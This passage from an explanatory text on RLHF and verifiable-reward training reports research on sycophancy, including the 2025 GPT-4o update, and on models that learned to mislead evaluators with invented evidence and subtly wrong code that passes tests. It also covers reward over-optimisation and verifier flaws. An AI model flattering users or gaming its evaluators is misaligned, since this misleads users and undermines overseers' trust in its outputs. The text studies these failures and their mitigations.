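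To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. Across all prompts, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned version.

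The researchers also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop optimisation from increasing it, but they haven't tested this in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Such a penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

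*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference data sets and found that the responses people chose were, on average, somewhat more validating than those they rejected. But ties were common, the size of the effect differed between the data sets, and many of the largest differences occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Penalising all agreement would therefore remove some good answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) looks for the origin of sycophancy in supervised fine-tuning data as well as in preferences, so labelers' comparisons may not be its only source.

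### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

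OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a few days later. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreement, and memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases. This assessment was early, and OpenAI gave no figures for each change's contribution.

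OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. Trials with users were unlikely to show whether the model was sycophantic, because they relied on much the same immediate approval as the new reward. Neither measure would capture the regret a user might feel a month after following encouragement they had enjoyed at the time.

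The ratings also came from the people who had asked the questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this makes sycophancy worse, since someone who holds a false belief is likely to rate agreement with it as correct. If they are right, independent labelers would be safer judges of factual answers, though less able to judge what a particular user needs.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These address the right problem, but OpenAI's two statements contain no evidence of how well the measures work.

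### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Satisfaction can also rise as answers become more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), an RLHF-trained model got the top satisfaction rating for more than 80% of its responses, a 48% increase from before training. On the Marketplace test, it used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and statements that are literally true but misleading.

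Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes it harder for people to notice mistakes. They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

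The researchers trained reading models with two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests instead, because people in a pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests. Each comparison used 250 questions, and evaluators weren't told which model had written the answer.

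| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. The last column is the false-positive rate, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained models, and in programming they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests.

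The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could be wrong yet still pass all the evaluators' tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

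But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment had serious flaws. The code cut the reading passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the policy couldn't have found the answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage. Since neither the policy nor the reward models could reliably distinguish true answers from false ones, the main way for the policy to increase its reward was to be more persuasive. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

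Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model but cut the passages as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two settings or the study with human evaluators.

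Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that cutting long inputs is common, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

That situation is realistic for some tasks, but the paper presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF. The human results still show that people can approve more wrong answers after a model has trained on a poorly informed reward. They don't show how often this happens when the reward model can check the source, and the repeat experiment suggests the effect may then be much smaller or absent.

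### Better-informed judges

Giving the judge the relevant passage is the simplest way to improve its decisions. If the judge still can't assess an answer, a second model can point out possible mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, so the judge was a language model. It was weaker than the policy would become during training.

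When the judge saw only the solution, the policy learned to get wrong answers approved, and accuracy peaked and then declined. In the other version, the same policy also acted as a critic that argued against each solution and received more reward when the judge rejected it. This raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which mattered more because developers without an answer key can't tell when a policy has passed its best point.

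The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early trials, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left too little room to explain a mistake. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the policy became more accurate but the critic fooled the judge with false objections. Earlier results with human judges were mixed. In one study cited by Kenton and colleagues, debate helped when skilled people argued the two sides but not when GPT-4 did.

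## The argument that the same recipe works for other tasks

Nothing in the mathematics of RLHF is specific to conversation. The reward model needs pairs in which people preferred one item to the other, and PPO needs a policy and a score. A team could use contracts, summaries or a robot's movements instead of chat answers and go through the same three stages. The argument that this would work has four premises:

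1. The base model already has much of the ability that the task requires.
2. People can judge results at the task more easily than they can produce them.
3. A reward model can learn that judgement from an affordable number of comparisons.
4. Optimising the policy against the reward model improves the work itself, and not only its appearance.

If a task meets all four conditions, training on demonstrations and comparisons should produce a model that does it well. Some tasks meet only some of the conditions. A base model's training data may include a lot about running companies, for example, but nobody can tell from a five-year plan whether it will succeed.

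### Reward modeling as a general programme

The idea predates chat assistants, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it as a research programme for AI in general in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Most of them worked at DeepMind, where researchers had trained agents on games that come with a score. The group wanted to move on to work that has no score, such as software engineering or running a business. Their proposal separates what an agent should achieve from how to achieve it. People teach the goal by giving feedback, which trains a reward model, and the agent learns how to reach that goal through reinforcement learning.

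Leike and colleagues assume, first, that a model can learn what users want accurately enough. Most people manage to learn what others want, they reason, and machine learning models had already learned other fuzzy concepts from enough labelled examples, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They also assume that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If so, people can train agents to do things that the people couldn't do themselves. Someone who demonstrates a winning game of Go has to know which moves lead to a win, but a judge only has to see who won, and the training algorithm works out which moves contributed to the win.

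These assumptions don't include the first premise, about the base model. Agents in 2018 often started with no training at all. But the researchers suggested that feedback might be more effective with an agent that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because people would have less to explain. Pre-training on huge amounts of text later produced models of roughly this kind. On the fourth premise, the researchers described the gaming of reward models as possibly the approach's greatest weakness, and they did not promise that the programme would succeed.

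Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their summarization methods could apply to "any task where humans can compare samples", and listed dialogue, translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music. After chat assistants succeeded, researchers began to cite that success as evidence that the method could work for other tasks. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) take the success of language models as a reason to test whether the same training procedure transfers to other domains, and try it on a video game.

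### Where researchers have reused the recipe

The table shows what data people or programs supplied in six cases.

| Task | Starting point | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (2017) | Untrained network | None | 700 per task |
| Atari games (2017) | Untrained network | None | 5,500 per game |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | Language model with up to 6.7 billion parameters | Existing summaries of about 120,000 posts | About 65,000 |
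| Answering questions with a web browser (2021) | GPT-3 | About 6,000 | About 21,500 |
| Chat (2022) | GPT-3 | About 13,000 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Navigation in a console game (2024) | Agent trained on 9,875 hours of human play | 300 | 100 to 500,000, all made by a rule |

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by giving contractors a description of one or two sentences and asking them to choose between pairs of clips lasting a second or two. Each choice took three to five seconds. With 700 choices, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. Backflips are easy to recognise but hard to reward with a formula, and the researchers taught one robot to do them in less than an hour with 900 comparisons.

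The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because an untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by accident and the labelers rewarded any progress towards doing so. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations. Their agents beat plain imitation in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, without using the games' scores in training.

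These agents all started with no ability, so the first premise isn't always necessary. An agent in a simulator can fail an enormous number of times, and people can see progress when a robot falls over slightly later than before. But a language model that started from random weights would almost never write a sentence, let alone one that a labeler could call better than another.

In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI started from models trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback over the users' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large that had only learned by imitation, the figure was 43%. Length explains part of the improvement, since labelers liked longer summaries and the models learned to write them. Adjusting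 for length lowered the figure for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback from 70% to 65%.

The researchers then gave the models news articles to summarize, which were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. The largest model trained with feedback on Reddit posts did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and clearly better than one that had only imitated Reddit summaries. The reward model's judgments of news summaries matched the labelers' 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%).

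This is a limited form of skill transfer, because the task was the same and the models had already seen news articles in pre-training. It suggests that a team that has collected comparisons for one kind of document may not have to start again for the next, but it provides no evidence that learning to summarise helps with a different task.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The model had to collect quotations and then write an answer that cited them. GPT-3 could already read and summarise, but it couldn't use the browser because it had never seen the command format, so people had to demonstrate the task first.

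The best version used best-of-n sampling, with 64 answers to each question. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that imitated the demonstrators perfectly would be expected to reach only 50%, so training on comparisons probably helped, although a model can also outperform the demonstrators by making fewer careless mistakes. With the citations removed, people preferred its answers to the most popular ones on Reddit 69% of the time.

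Reinforcement learning helped less than choosing among many answers. Compared with the imitation model, people preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning 58% of the time and the best of 64 answers 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also found that carefully tuning the imitation model closed much of the gap they had first seen. A team that reuses the recipe may therefore need good demonstrations and a reward model more than it needs PPO.

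InstructGPT came after the work on summarization and web browsing, so chat was itself a reuse of the method. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu worked on all three projects, and dialogue was on the 2020 list of tasks to try. This history supports the argument, because the method moved between tasks several times before it reached chat. But much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers who chose tasks where people could compare results quickly, and failed attempts are less likely to be published.

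Jelley and colleagues applied the whole procedure to an agent that plays the online game Bleeding Edge. Each player starts on an island and runs to one of three pads that launch them into the match. The researchers wanted an agent that always used one particular pad. Their base agent had learned to imitate more than a year of recorded play and reached one of the three pads 56% of the time. Fine-tuning on 300 good runs raised this to 89%. An agent trained only on those 300 runs reached a pad about 80% of the time, so pre-training helped.

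Next, the researchers trained a reward model and used reinforcement learning. This taught the agent to go to the left pad consistently, but after a day of training for the right pad it succeeded only about 40% of the time. Half of its attempts began on the right-hand side of the island, and from there the fine-tuned agent almost never ran to the right pad, so the algorithm had few successes to reinforce. The researchers solved the problem by first fine-tuning the agent on the 20% of its recorded runs that the reward model scored highest.

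Jelley and colleagues ranked runs in this experiment with a rule instead of human judgements. Runs that reached the chosen pad came first, then runs that reached another pad, and then shorter runs. The study shows that the training stages work on a very different kind of model, but it can't show whether people's judgements are good enough for harder tasks.

### Measuring what a base model can already do

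Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more common, so the model needs some successes to start with. Researchers use a measure called pass@k to estimate how many tasks a model can solve at least occasionally. They let the model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct.

An estimate from exactly k attempts depends heavily on luck. Researchers therefore generate a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

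pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible selections, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The model's score is the average over all the problems in a test.

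Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for somebody who asks once. With enough attempts, though, the base model covers more problems.

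### Whether training adds ability or brings it out

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These are results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of competition mathematics, with the harder set first.

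| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt. The share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts hardly changed early in training, then fell as training continued. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

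A model could reach a correct number by luck in that many attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school math problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Lucky answers are less likely in programming, because a program has to pass every test, and the pattern there was the same.

Yue and colleagues think the cause is that the policy learns only from its own attempts. Those attempts are mostly close to what the base model would write, and the ones that differ more usually fail, so training discourages them. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's, because those solutions contained methods the model rarely or never produced on its own.

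These results support the first premise, since the models had most of their mathematical skill before the training. They also suggest that if a base model can't do a task even once in hundreds of attempts, comparisons alone probably won't teach it, and people will have to supply demonstrations, as they did to teach WebGPT to use its browser.

However, whether a correct answer counts as "already present" in a model depends on how many attempts one allows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof. A model that is right once in 256 attempts is also of little use to a person who can't pick out the right answer, so making that answer common is useful even if it adds nothing new.

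### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some later work supports their view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve each of them within 64 attempts, and an average of 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. The study concludes that short training mostly brings out existing ability, but longer training can also improve reasoning modestly.

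Other researchers have trained models to solve problems that the models couldn't solve at first. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model had to find paths through branching networks. The base model couldn't solve the hardest version of the task, but it learned to do so when easier versions were added to the training mixture. The proposed explanation is that the model learns habits from easy problems, such as following one branch to its end and then backtracking, and that these make a correct attempt at a hard problem much more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model if it follows a suitable curriculum.

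Models may also gain new abilities by combining skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on puzzles where it had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with given numbers. The model could then solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, and puzzles with structures it hadn't seen.

It is less clear how much skill a model needs before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-step problems during fine-tuning learned to solve chains of three to five steps. A model that had learned each step separately, but had never seen any two combined, didn't improve. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a more favourable result for models that learned the component skills by fine-tuning and then learned to combine them through reinforcement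 learning. They did better on unfamiliar combinations than models fine-tuned directly on combined problems, but worse on familiar ones. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. In both, reinforcement learning could not teach the component skills, so the model had to learn them beforehand.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the clearest exception to Yue and colleagues' pattern. It studied agents that use tools to look up information. As the number of attempts grew, the trained agent pulled further ahead of the base model instead of falling behind. However, training had mainly made some of the base model's existing strategies more common, and most of the improvement was in how the agent used the information it found.

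Both can be true. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so no realistic test would find a success. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. Training has made the model able to do a task it effectively couldn't do before, by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. So on long tasks, bringing out existing ability can amount to creating new ability, though the two look quite different for short answers.

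These experiments don't establish an upper limit for current models. They used fairly small models, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. The experiments also rewarded correct answers, whereas with a learned reward model, the KL penalty usually leaves less room for discovery.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Leike and colleagues support their second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an impractically long time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems of this kind have no fast method for finding a solution, which would make finding a solution harder than checking one.

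The analogy fits tasks where a judge can tell that a solution is good by examining it. It is weaker where people want the *best* solution, because a trip that visits every point may still be far longer than necessary, and checking that no shorter one exists can be very hard. But a judge can see which of two trips is shorter without knowing the shortest, and many such comparisons are enough to move a policy toward shorter trips. Business strategies have no equivalent of length to measure, and a judge may be unable to rank even two of them.

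Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging whether "yes" is correct takes as much work as answering. They argue that asking for an explanation makes judging the easier task again, because people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can write one. That works for a proof, but the experiments in which models learned to defend wrong answers persuasively suggest that it is riskier for an argument about a long document.

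They also list work that people can't judge unaided. Machine code is too technical, a corporate network has too many parts, and the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem may not appear for years. An expert or a good tool can help with machine code, but expertise doesn't let a judge see effects that haven't happened yet.

Long outputs are hard to judge, even for experts. A person can compare two short functions in minutes, but in a program of 10,000 lines, one faulty line may matter more than all the others. If a careful review takes as long as writing the program, judging it loses most of its advantage over writing it.

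Research has the same difficulty. Leike and colleagues point out that peer reviewers routinely assess papers they would have found hard to write. But a reviewer who doesn't repeat the experiments has to trust the reported results. That trust may be tolerable when authors have reputations to protect, but it is riskier when a training algorithm rewards whatever reviewers approve.

### Helping people judge

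WebGPT's quotations were one attempt to make answers easier to judge. Labelers only had to check whether the quoted passages supported an answer and came from trustworthy sources, instead of researching whether the answer was true. Nakano and colleagues say this makes feedback more accurate and labelers more likely to agree, and also lets readers check the sources.

It also encourages the model to choose quotations that labelers will find convincing, even if the quotations don't represent the evidence fairly. The researchers saw early signs of this, as WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions in a question. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers suggested having models look for evidence for and against a claim. Kenton and colleagues' later experiments with a critic gave this idea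 some support.

Leike and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method, recursive reward modeling. People first train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help judge harder work, and repeat. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would be too slow, so one assistant could summarise the plot, another could check the grammar and a third could describe how the characters develop. Each job is much simpler than writing a novel, and people could train the assistants with ordinary reward modeling.

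The method depends on dividing the judgement among assistants without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel is funny, the policy can write duller novels without losing reward. Mistakes may also build up, since an assistant that misses plot holes will help train a policy that writes them. Leike and colleagues call this an important open question. They suggest training some agents to look for other agents' mistakes, which might stop small errors from growing.

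The second premise is therefore true of many tasks, but it requires that judging be practical to do thousands of times, as well as easier in principle. The people judging must also be able to see the faults that matter.

### Whether a reward model can learn the judgement

For chat and summaries, reward models have agreed with labelers almost as often as labelers agree with one another, so the third premise holds reasonably well there. Some simple judgements take very little data. Jelley and colleagues' reward model ranked more than 90% of test pairs correctly after about 100 comparisons. It did better when it started from the pre-trained agent than from random weights, which suggests that a base model with relevant knowledge also makes the judgement easier to learn.

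Reward models improve slowly with more data on harder judgements. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 points for WebGPT and 1.1 points for summaries. At those rates, a gain of five points would take about 7 times as many comparisons for WebGPT and 23 times as many for summaries.

The cost depends mainly on how long each comparison takes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. If a lawyer needed an hour to compare two contracts, 20,000 comparisons would take 20,000 hours and cost $1 million to $2 million at the $50 to $100 an hour that Mercor pays professionals. A large developer can afford this for a valuable task, but hardly for every profession. The estimate also assumes that one lawyer's opinion per pair is enough.

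### Whether optimising the score improves the work

Every comparison judged by people partly supports the fourth premise. People preferred the summaries, researched answers and chat responses of models trained with human feedback to those of models that had only imitated demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues also wanted to test whether spending the same money on demonstrations would have improved summaries as much, but they couldn't afford to.

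Over-optimisation occurs in other tasks as well as in chat. When OpenAI optimised a summarisation model too heavily against its reward model, the model described a man considering taking up gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" starting. In the game Pong, an agent trained only on comparisons collected at the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going forever. Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new Atari agent on it, and found that the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

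New comparisons can correct those failures because anybody can see that the summary is nonsense and that the rally never ends. But a contract with one badly drafted clause may look better than a sound one to the people comparing them. New comparisons from the same people would then teach the reward model to prefer the flawed contract.

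## Tasks whose answers can be checked

People who compare contracts may overlook a badly drafted clause, and a reward model trained on their choices will then fail to penalize it. A program that checks arithmetic answers against an answer key doesn't have this problem, and it takes almost no compute to run. Where such a program exists, developers can use it instead of a reward model.

### What makes a task checkable

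A task is checkable if developers have a verifier for it, meaning a procedure that takes any response, decides whether it is correct, and is cheap enough to run on every response the policy writes in training. Three properties matter here, and people often treat them as one:

- There is a fact of the matter, so whether a response is correct doesn't depend on who judges it.
- A cheap test can establish that fact.
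- The test covers everything people want from the response.

A verifier can be built for a task only if there is a fact about whether an answer is correct and that fact can be tested with little effort. Whether a model trained hard against the verifier turns out as people hoped depends on how much of what they want the test checks.

| Response | Fact of the matter? | Cheap test? | Full coverage? |
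|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a competition problem | Yes | Yes, an answer key | Yes, if only the answer matters |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes, a proof checker | Only if the formal statement is the intended one |
| Software patch | Mostly | Yes, a test suite | No |
| Customer refund | Often | Only in simple cases | No |
| Forecast | Yes, eventually | Only after the event | Mostly, over many forecasts |
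| Condolence letter | Hardly | No | No |

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. But it can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem, as Gupta and Joshi point out in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Suppose a mathematician wants a theorem about primes and mistakenly writes a statement about every even prime above 2. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof. One audit covered by the survey produced 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, ranging from empty statements like this one to statements that nobody could prove.

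Passing a test suite shows that a patch gives the expected output on the tested inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the patch may still fail on inputs the tests omit. It may also pass the tests but be too tangled for anyone to change safely a year later.

Some refund decisions are easier to check than others. If a customer returns an unused item within 30 days and has the receipt, a program can apply the company's rules. If the customer says the parcel arrived broken, the claim is either true or false, but it is hard to verify. If the rules allow exceptions for loyal customers, two sensible managers could decide differently.

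Developers can check a forecast only after the outcome is known, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether "70%" was a good estimate. They can still score many forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the event's real chance. If that chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. Developers can avoid the wait by using past events, but then they have to make sure that the model didn't read about the outcome in pre-training.

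A program can reliably check a condolence letter's length and the spelling of the dead person's name, but these checks have very little to do with whether the letter comforts anybody.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works like RLHF, except that a verifier supplies the reward. A correct response usually earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Developers need problems with known answers or tests, but nobody has to compare responses. According to Lambert's *Training Overview*, Tülu 3's developers used RLVR for a small final stage with about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek then used it on a much larger scale.

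DeepSeek's algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. Instead of using a value function to estimate how much reward to expect, GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of responses.
2. The verifier gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. This gives the response's advantage.
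4. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, and the algorithm updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty.

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the two correct solutions more likely and those in the other six less likely.

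| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct solution gets a larger advantage when fewer of the eight solutions are correct. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The correct solutions' advantages add up to 2.65 when one is right, 3.46 when two are right and 4 when four are right, so the policy learns the most from problems it solves about half the time.

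GRPO assigns credit crudely. In the earlier example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", it penalises all the words equally, whereas an accurate value function would single out "Sydney" as the mistake. But an accurate value function is hard to train for long reasoning, because the model may later correct what it has written, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a half-finished solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives this as one argument for GRPO. In the same paper's tests on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage seems to be that it uses fewer computing resources. Lambert notes that GRPO often runs with far more responses per prompt, which uses up part of the saving. DeepSeekMath's training used 64 per prompt.

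The algorithm and the source of the reward are separate choices. For example, DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a learned reward model, and this raised the model's score on school mathematics from 82.9% to 88.2% and on harder competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### How mathematics moved from human labels to checks

At first, researchers taught models mathematics mainly by demonstration. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had people write GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school math problems with worked solutions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of the problems, but progress was slow. A naive extrapolation suggested that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems.

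Cobbe and colleagues then had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A second model learned to predict these marks and chose the best of 100 solutions to each test problem. This helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. They called the second model a verifier, but it only estimated correctness, and researchers would now call it an outcome reward model. It could also be over-optimised. In a test with a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell.

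An answer key can't show whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning or luck, so OpenAI next tried much more detailed human labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. To use the labelers' time well, they mainly chose solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

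A process reward model trained on these labels chose among many solutions from a version of GPT-4 and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model learned from the same solutions. The labels in that experiment came from the large process reward model because human labels were too expensive.

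Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the step labels in this data set are wrong. Later researchers found ways to label steps without annotators, which *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews. Math-Shepherd, for example, has a model continue a solution from a given step several times and rates the step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to label the steps of proofs.

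### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that it released with R1 in January 2025, without supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations or learned rewards. It applied GRPO directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, using two fixed rules as the reward. One rewarded a correct final answer, or a program that passed its tests. The other rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. DeepSeek's mathematics data contained 26,000 problems but no proofs, because proofs were hard to check.

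In each of the 10,400 training steps, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million responses. Even at one minute per response, a person would have needed almost 89,000 hours to judge them all.

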